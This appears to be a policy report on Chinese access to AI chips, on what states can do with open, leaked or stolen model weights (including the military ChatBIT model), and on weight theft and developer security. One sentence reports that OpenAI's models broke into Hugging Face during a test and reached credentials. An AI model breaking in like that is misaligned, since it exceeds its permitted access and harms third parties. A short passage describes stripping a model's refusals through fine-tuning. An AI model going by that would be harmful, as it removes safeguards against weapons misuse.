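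ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rental supplies roughly a fifth of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, and a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100s. In April, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, had put rental's share of the total at more than a third. It has since adopted a new model of China's computing supply, so the lower estimate may reflect better accounting more than a real decline.

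This channel is narrowing. According to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia reportedly began requiring foreign cloud customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China shortly before the November rule. Bloomberg has since reported spare computing capacity in the region. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

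### Smuggling

Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought at least seven chip-smuggling cases since early 2025. The House Select Committee on China lists six of them. The seventh, in Taiwan, comes from a New York Times investigation, which The Business Times published as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

| Date | Case | Value | Status |
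|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nvidia servers diverted through Singapore | Not given | Three people charged |
| August 2025 | ALX Solutions, a California company | Tens of millions of dollars | Two charged |
| November 2025 | A Florida property company | $3.9 million received from China | Four charged |
| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper, involving H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | One guilty plea, two charged |
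| March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates | $2.5 billion | Three indicted |
| March 2026 | 750 servers ordered through Thai companies | $170 million, attempted | Three charged |
| August 2026 | 74 Blackwell servers sent from Taiwan | Nearly $40 million | Nine charged, one of them an Nvidia employee |

The Super Micro case accounts for most of the money. The indictment alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw and two associates diverted Nvidia-powered servers to China through Malaysia and deceived the auditors meant to check on them. Feith says it would be the largest export-control case in American history, though the charges are still unproven.

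Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, faces an official allegation that it illegally diverted chips, which it denies. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on an internal block list by the summer of 2025. The Business Times reports, citing shipping records, that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to the company over the following eight months. In late November 2026 the American government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

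#### DeepSeek's Blackwells

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips. In February 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia", and that he or she expected the company to remove technical traces of which chips it had used. In the committee's account, the official gave no evidence. The US government has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so if the chips are in Inner Mongolia, someone almost certainly smuggled them.

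In November, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee. A model's weights start as random numbers that depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on the hardware that generates them. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce those traces in published Chinese models. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

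The matches are very unlikely to be coincidence. A search that large should produce a chance match of about 8 standard deviations, but the weakest result reported for the six models is 20. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. However, it identifies only the chips that created the starting weights, and DePue infers that the same kind of chip did the training.

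The findings fit the official allegations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, and Unemployment Labs estimates that its training took 2,000 to 2,500 chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. That is consistent with the alleged "several thousand". Moonshot's Kimi K3 matches the same chips, as expected if Kratsios was right about the GB300s in Thailand. But the weights don't show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells abroad, so the study is much stronger evidence that it used them than that anyone smuggled them.

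#### How much gets through

Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) The alleged value of the seven court cases adds up to about $2.9 billion, which would buy some 41,000 Blackwells at the Malaysian project's cost of roughly $70,000 per chip. That is about 93,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of the median estimate and a third of the low end. The gap doesn't refute the estimate, because courts see only the smuggling that investigators catch. If the estimate is right, most of the smuggling has never come before a court.

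Prices suggest that smugglers supply much less than Chinese buyers want. An unnamed person cited by CNA said mainland sellers were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server in late October, triple the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). The servers in the Taiwanese case were worth about $540,000 each. Even allowing for differences between models, buyers in China pay several times what the machines cost elsewhere.

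In November 2026 Reuters examined more than 150 publicly available Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around restricted H100, H200 and H800 processors. The buyers include universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (2026), which carried the review, notes that the total covers plans as well as finished installations, and buildings and power systems as well as chips. One facility in Gansu was due to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived.

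The documents also do not show how any of the chips got to China. Some may be there legally, since Nvidia could sell H800s to Chinese customers until October 2023. Procurement records show that a blacklisted university with military ties bought H200s in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

### Foundry orders through other companies

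Since 2020, a strict American export ban has barred Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, from ordering chips from TSMC. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made chiplet, a small die combined with others in one package, inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. According to the House Select Committee on China, TSMC had made nearly three million of these chiplets for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own product and then diverted them to Huawei.

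TSMC faced a potential penalty of $1 billion. The committee presents the diversion as established, but it cites no criminal conviction.

Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two of these chiplets, so the order of three million could have supplied up to 1.5 million 910Cs, each roughly comparable to an H100. This one front-company order may therefore have given China more computing power than all the smuggling in Epoch's median estimate, if Huawei could get enough memory to go with the chiplets.

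BIS tightened the rules for foundries in January 2025 and again in November 2026.

### Domestic chips

Nvidia shipped 678,000 of the roughly 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 per cent of the market, Cambricon 5, Baidu's chip unit 4 and Hygon 3. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, but they were almost certainly not licensed H200s, which did not arrive until August.

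Unit counts overstate how much computing power Chinese makers produce, because their chips are weaker. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. The institute counts five Ascend 910Cs as one B300, so its range corresponds to 310,000 to 800,000 Huawei chips. At its first-half pace, Huawei would ship more than 1.1 million chips for the year. IDC's count probably includes weaker chips and some that Huawei built earlier. It also conflicts with an American official estimate, cited by the committee, that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

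#### Memory and manufacturing

Memory is probably the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to feed it data quickly. In late 2025, the Institute for Progress projected that China's own HBM output in 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. To build more, Huawei would need stockpiled or imported memory.

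Manufacturing is the other constraint. Since 2019 the Netherlands has kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, out of China. Chinese factories therefore still struggle to make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation. The institute estimated the yield, or share of usable chips, at 5 to 20 per cent for Huawei's Ascends and 60 to 80 per cent for Blackwells. When it wrote, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found stockpiled foreign components.

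Researchers disagree about whether the controls are helping China's chip makers in the long run. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that fear of losing foreign supplies persuaded Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which decades of government pressure had failed to do. It cites a forecast that domestic makers will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Feith replies that China's push for self-reliance is much older than the controls, and that China has come to dominate industries the United States never restricted in this way, such as solar panels and batteries. Both could be right, since a company can sell many more chips at home and still fall further behind Nvidia in quality.

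#### Software and training

Most Chinese AI companies write their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The domestic alternatives come from a dozen chip makers whose software is incompatible with one another's, according to the House Select Committee on China. A developer who switches has to rewrite and retest the code that keeps thousands of chips working together. DeepSeek is now moving its libraries from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

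In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, hit persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, keeping the Ascends for inference. DeepSeek will reportedly try again with its next major model. Huawei has said that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

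The best evidence that a Chinese developer can train a model without Nvidia chips is LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the weights. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding a match, but it is consistent with Meituan's account. Few other developers seem to have done the same. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Nvidia's Hopper chips, even though Alibaba designs its own AI chips and has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of one type. Developers have used domestic chips mostly for inference, where a chip can be useful without exchanging data quickly with thousands of others.

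### How much computing power does China have?

The most recent estimate of China's total computing power is 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, including capacity rented abroad. It comes from the Institute for Progress, as reported by the Russian trade publication ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute expected 8.8 million in 2027 and put American computing power for training at about 16 times China's. It made the forecast before the November rule and assumed that rented capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, so the 2027 figure is too high if the rule works.

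ChinaTalk's figures for November imply that China has about 6 million H100-equivalents, some 30 per cent more than the institute's estimate. This assumes that 1.2 million H100-equivalents are a fifth of the total.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips for the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, was about a third of China's total, which makes the total about 2 million. Replacing the median with the low and high ends of Epoch's range, and holding everything else fixed, gives a rough range of 1.6 to 2.9 million for the total. The true uncertainty is wider, because estimates of domestic output and rented capacity also have errors.

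*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a smaller American lead of five to one in early 2025, but it covered only identified clusters and counted them by location, so chips in Malaysia rented by Chinese developers would not have counted as Chinese. Annual production doesn't show who will use the chips either, because many of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that the United States is expected to produce in 2026 will go to customers in other countries. The institute's ratio of 16 to 1 avoids both problems in principle, but a modest change in which chips are judged good enough for training would change it considerably.

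## What can a state do with weights it did not train?

A state that holds a model's weights can run the model in private, train it further on its own data, shrink it to fit weaker chips and remove its refusals. The developer cannot prevent this, and for a small model the changes take a tiny fraction of the computing power that pretraining took. But the weights don't include the training data or the training recipe, and they don't improve when the developer's later models do. Serving a large model to thousands of officials also takes far more chips than tuning a small one.

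All of this applies to open, leaked and stolen weights. The best-known military example is ChatBIT. Researchers with links to the Chinese military built it on Meta's LLaMA and described it in a 2024 paper. Published accounts disagree about which generation of LLaMA the researchers used, and so about whether the weights had leaked or Meta had released them openly.

### Running the model in private

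A state that has a model's weights can run them with good, free software on a computer that has enough memory, and it can disconnect that computer from the internet. Queries then stay inside the building, so officials can ask about classified documents. The developer also cannot switch the model off the way Anthropic did for its API customers in June 2026.

A model trained by someone else can be quick to set up. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 26 July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on model design. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, reports that the model was answering questions on 28 July, eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software.

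A state can use a model on secret material without training it further, because staff can paste documents into the query. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens at a time, roughly 750,000 English words. Recent documents can also tell the model about events after its training data ends, which no borrowed model knows about on its own. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued in August 2024 that large models cannot replace up-to-date intelligence.

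### Training the model further

In fine-tuning, the holder picks up the training where the developer stopped, and the rule of six operations per weight per token still applies. Tuning a model with 13 billion weights on a billion tokens takes

6 × (13 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 7.8 × 10^19 FLOP.

Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 54 hours on one H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens takes a thousand times as much computation.

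| Training a model with 13 billion weights | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 short dialogues (assuming 500 tokens each) | 50 million | 3.9 × 10^18 | Under 3 hours |
| Fine-tuning on a large set of examples | 1 billion | 7.8 × 10^19 | 54 hours |
| Further pretraining on a new language or subject | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10^21 | 226 days |
| Pretraining from scratch | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | About 6 years |

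These times count one pass through the data and assume that the chip has enough memory. Ordinary fine-tuning stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, a correction to it, and two running averages that set the size of the next correction. At two bytes per number, a model with 13 billion weights needs 104 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory needed to adapt a model by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids. A 5,120 by 5,120 grid, the size used in LLaMA-13B, has about 26 million weights. LoRA might add two thin strips, 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, whose product is a grid of the full size. Together the strips have about 82,000 weights, 0.3 per cent of the original. The corrections and running averages that training stores for each weight being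 trained then take up very little memory, and the whole job fits on one graphics card.

Further pretraining suits a state that needs a language or subject the developer neglected. According to Slator's *BigTranslate China*, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and two partner organisations released a translation model in July 2023 that was built on LLaMA and covered more than 100 languages. The 100-billion-token run in the table would take under four days on 64 H100s.

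Large models are harder to fine-tune, mostly because of memory. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, so fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about 18 chip-days of arithmetic. But at 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 5.6 terabytes, which fills the memory of 70 H100s before training starts.

A model can repeat passages it was trained on, so a state that tunes a model on classified files has to treat the new weights as classified too. Haver reports that researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science complained in 2023 that they had too little suitable text for training intelligence models, partly because state secrets are hard to use. A state-owned Chinese defence institute nevertheless applied in December 2024 for a patent on training a military model with human, signals and satellite intelligence, though the application doesn't show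 that anyone has built the system.

### Removing refusals

Developers use post-training to make commercial models decline some requests, such as help with building weapons. Anyone who holds the weights can remove these refusals with further training. Military users have a reason to do this, since their ordinary work involves weapons and targets.

Some models had few safeguards to remove in the first place. In a US Senate (2023) letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators also pointed out that a company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but those people can keep using a model that has been released.

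### Compressing the model

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. A state that has the weights can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This shrinks the file and gives the chip less to read for each token, usually with a small loss of quality.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the sizes of several models at 16 and 8 bits per weight. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 30 billion weights, shrinks from 56.9 to 29.0 gibibytes at 8 bits (a gibibyte is about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte). Another, with 27 billion, shrinks only from 51.8 to 28.8 because some parts stay at 16 bits. LLaMA-13B's 13 billion weights would take 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 6.5 at 4 bits, which fits on a good laptop.

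Quantisation is most useful to states with weak or few chips. It offers little further saving on Kimi K3, because Moonshot already trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and published it in that format.

### What the file leaves out

Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and recipe private, though Apertus is an exception. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) points out that Meta disclosed neither for Llama. That falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open AI, which requires a complete description of the data and all the code. Without the data and recipe, a state that holds only the weights can't rebuild the model to correct a fault, and will find it harder to detect flaws that the developer left in, by accident or on purpose.

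A state that holds a model's weights also isn't guaranteed the next version. *JFinBench* (2026) tested models on recent Japanese financial certification exams. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by giving Kimi K3 more post-training, scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 at the same size. Moonshot published those weights too, but it didn't have to, and a state with a leaked or stolen model can't count on a second leak. A newer design can also beat a much larger older one. On the same exams, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored three models with about a trillion weights each, though it has roughly half as many.

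### Chips for many users

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, shows how much hardware the largest open weights require. Its published file is about 1.56 terabytes, so holding it in memory takes at least 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Storing every weight at 4 bits would take 1.4 terabytes, or 18 H100s, but Moonshot kept some parts at higher precision.

All of Kimi K3's weights have to be in memory, because this mixture-of-experts model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and the next token may need a different 16. The chips also need memory to keep track of each conversation.

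vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a free program for running models, puts the minimum at 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The model barely fits on a single machine with eight of the newer B300s. For efficient service, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Hyperstack.

Serving many users at once raises the total much further. In benchmarks on vLLM's *Kimi K3* page, a group of 16 Blackwell chips handled up to 56 sessions at once in tests that imitate long tasks with many steps. If 5 per cent of a ministry's 10,000 officials used the model at the same time, it would need nine such groups, or 144 chips, to serve the 500 sessions. At roughly $70,000 per chip, as in the ByteDance project in Malaysia, these would cost about $10 million, before electricity and staff. The ministry could need far fewer chips, because simple questions take less computing and 56 sessions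 may not be the most a group can handle.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing would do little to stop a Chinese ministry from renting a cluster this size, because the cluster amounts to about 5 million TPP and the threshold is 12 million. But a ministry with secrets to protect would be unlikely to send them to a data centre abroad, so it needs chips at home. The vLLM page also links to a version of Kimi K3 for Huawei's Ascend chips, which China can make itself.

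### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, under a licence for noncommercial research. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that in early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and that copies spread through file-sharing networks within days.

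Meta didn't deny the leak. It defended its decision to share the model with researchers and asked websites to take the copies down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice that GitHub, a code-sharing site, passed on to one user. In it, Meta called the copy an unauthorised distribution of its property. As with open weights, Meta could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

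Blumenthal and Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They thought Meta should have known the weights would spread, since it had given them to many researchers with few protections. The weights got out through people Meta had given them to, or someone close to those people, without a break-in, so this was different from theft by a foreign government.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT comes from *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a paper published in June 2024 in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted an existing model to build one intended for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. Two of the six authors work at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at two civilian universities in Beijing. The group acknowledges a grant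 from the city's natural science foundation. The paper doesn't establish that the PLA ordered the model.

#### Which LLaMA?

Pomfret and Pang of Reuters first reported the model in November 2024, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They named its base as Llama 2 13B but gave Llama 2's release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023. Both models come in a 13-billion-weight size, which explains much of the confusion. A few days later, the Foundation for American Innovation quoted the same Reuters passage with the words "an earlier Llama 13B", so Reuters had apparently corrected it.

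Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, made a similar mistake. He wrote that ChatBIT's base model derives from Llama 2, but cited the paper for the first LLaMA and that model's training set of one trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, still gives the base as Llama-2-13b.

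Zhang and colleagues call their base model "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and the English abstract. Meta used that spelling, with no 2, for the first generation, so the base was almost certainly the first LLaMA, which Meta never released openly.

Whether ChatBIT is a case of leaked weights depends on where the team got the file. A university researcher could have obtained it legitimately by applying to Meta, but by 2024 anyone could download a copy, so the leak is the likelier source. The source probably made little difference, because Llama 2 had been freely available for almost a year when the paper appeared, and the team could have done the same work with it.

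Chinese defence researchers did use Llama 2 elsewhere. Cheung describes a study in which employees of AVIC, the state aircraft manufacturer, used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program handled moment-to-moment manoeuvres. In simulation, the combination raised the score for jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 per cent.

Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA is unauthorised, but it has few ways to enforce the ban.

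#### Training data and tests

The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. They very likely used LoRA, since Cheung cites their paper when describing it. If the average record had 500 tokens, one pass through the data would take less than three hours on an H100.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She was comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data, and LLaMA had already been pretrained. But 100,000 records is also small for fine-tuning, since Singapore's national programme used almost 17 million pairs.

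The researchers compared ChatBIT with only one other model, Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that academics had also built on LLaMA. They scored both models' answers to military questions with standard measures of similarity to a reference answer. BLEU counts how many of the answer's short word sequences also appear in the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 similarly compare single words and word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order.

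| Measure | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.59 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. The scores can't support that, because none of these measures checks whether an answer is true. If the reference is "The laboratory opened in 1992", the wrong answer "The laboratory opened in 1982" shares four of its five words, while the correct answer "It dates from 1992" shares only one. This matters here because the stated reason for building ChatBIT was that existing models make things up.

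A lead of two or three points could also come largely from style. ChatBIT was trained on military dialogues and Vicuna was not, so ChatBIT would tend to phrase its answers more like the references even if it had no more knowledge. Comparing ChatBIT with a stronger model would have been more informative, as would having analysts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Cheung, who takes a more favourable view, describes sample answers to two questions. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and correct account of the laboratory's work, while Vicuna gave an incorrect one. Asked about a method of evaluating weapons, ChatBIT answered in depth and Vicuna superficially. The researchers chose which examples to print, so these show what ChatBIT can do at its best, not how often it fails.

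Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The figure describes those other models, not ChatBIT, and seems to come from Vicuna's developers. In March 2023 they announced that Vicuna reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. ChatGPT then ran on a model older than GPT-4.

The researchers also did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, though they hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation goes beyond the evidence when it writes that the PLA already had a Llama-derived model "deployed".

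#### Was the base model too weak to matter?

A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that the alleged role of a "single and outdated version" of an open-source model was irrelevant. The Foundation for American Innovation worries far more about open weights than Meta does, but it too plays down Llama 13B, calling it not particularly powerful. It notes that by late 2024 a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivalled the much larger Llama 3 70B on most benchmarks. Chinese researchers could therefore have used a better domestic model as their base.

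It replies that Meta had promised to keep publishing the weights of bigger and better models, and that a model good enough to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would let China reach the state of the art overnight. The ChatBIT paper lends this some support because its method works on any base model. A team that can tune LLaMA can also tune its successors, given enough memory, and benefit from each improvement with little extra work.

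The objection is right about ChatBIT itself, which gave the PLA little that it lacked. The reply is right that open weights would get much stronger, but the expected source was Meta. Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of multi-step office work when it was released in July 2026. An American rule against publishing weights would not have kept either company's models from the Chinese military.

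## Have governments stolen the weights of leading models?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a government stole the weights of a leading model. Two leaks of weights are publicly known, neither with a known government role, as are several thefts of other secrets from AI companies. Public reports are a poor guide to whether governments have stolen weights, because a state that did so would have good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic says that no leading developer, including itself, is secure against the most capable states.

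### Leaks and thefts on record

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, counts one case and "arguably two" in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first is LLaMA, and the second is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024 and came close to GPT-4's performance. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. He described the file as a compressed copy of an older model, which may be why RAND wrote "arguably".

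The strongest evidence of theft for a foreign government comes from a trade-secrets case about documents, not model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of documents in 2022 and 2023, some of them about how Google runs its AI data centres. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Mahmood (2026) writes in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the House Select Committee on China, that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers prompted the thefts.

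In early 2023, an intruder stole design information from the internal messaging system where OpenAI staff discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. According to SC Media's *OpenAI breach in 2023 raises national security concerns*, OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and did not tell the FBI. The intruder apparently did not reach training data or algorithms, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

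In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key that let them use unreleased Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reports that Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it and that the contractors never reached the weights. In July 2026, during a test that went wrong, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many developers' published models, and reached internal datasets and credentials, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*.

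States have tried to steal the weights of leading models. Mahmood cites an OpenAI disclosure that a Chinese espionage group sent the company's employees personalised, deceptive emails, though he does not say that any worked.

Ding and the OpenAI intruder both took know-how, which is harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that a company can keep weights on a few servers, but training methods are also in code, chat messages and employees' memories, and can leak in a conversation.

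### Accusations and rumours

The American government's main public accusation is that American models are being copied through queries. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", mostly from China, according to CNAS (2026). The day before, a House committee approved a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Officials and companies often call this kind of copying theft, so a headline about stolen American models may not refer to stolen weights.

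Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, made the stronger claim, telling the committee that insiders believe states "regularly" steal frontier weights. His only source is a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, and he names no insider, model or incident. He also repeats a joke among researchers at one American developer that the company should call itself the leading Chinese AI lab, since China is probably spying on everything the company does. The joke is evidence that employees suspect theft, but not that anyone has seen it.

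A security vendor's report of a black market in stolen frontier weights is convincing only if it names the model and someone has checked the file on offer against the developer's weights.

### How developers protect weights

RAND's 2024 study, still the usual starting point, lists 38 routes by which someone could obtain a model's weights, in nine categories. The routes range from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights. RAND also counts copying a model through its answers as one of the routes. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the routes against real targets, though not necessarily AI companies. RAND judged eight of the 38 feasible only for states or groups with similar resources.

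The study then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
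| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level adds to the measures of the one below. At SL2 a company keeps weights only on servers and hires outsiders to test its defences. At SL3 staff can work with the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and the company runs a programme to detect disloyal employees. At SL4 the company keeps the weights in isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

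RAND based the levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists. The experts largely agreed about what weak attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do, so the line between SL4 and SL5 is less certain than the one between SL1 and SL2.

A limit on outgoing data protects model weights because the files are so large. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second and about two weeks at ten megabits per second, and a thief has to go unnoticed for all of that time. The limit doesn't protect small files, such as a page of notes on how the company trained the model.

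### How good is the protection?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten of the company's protections, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights, and hourly logins for privileged accounts. The programme is meant to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic wrote that nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders were outside its scope, and that stopping them would take more investment than the company had yet made.

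Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It therefore does not claim that its programme stops the employees best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so by Anthropic's own description its protection fell somewhat short of SL3 in this respect.

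In August Anthropic repeated the exclusions and added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard. According to rud.is, Anthropic also withheld caveats about six of the ten protections and did not say which six.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3. The report cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments because RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security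 Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site.

That objection matters for the exact score but much less for the question of states, because Anthropic had already conceded the point in its own reports. OpenAI did not concede it. In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI replied that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

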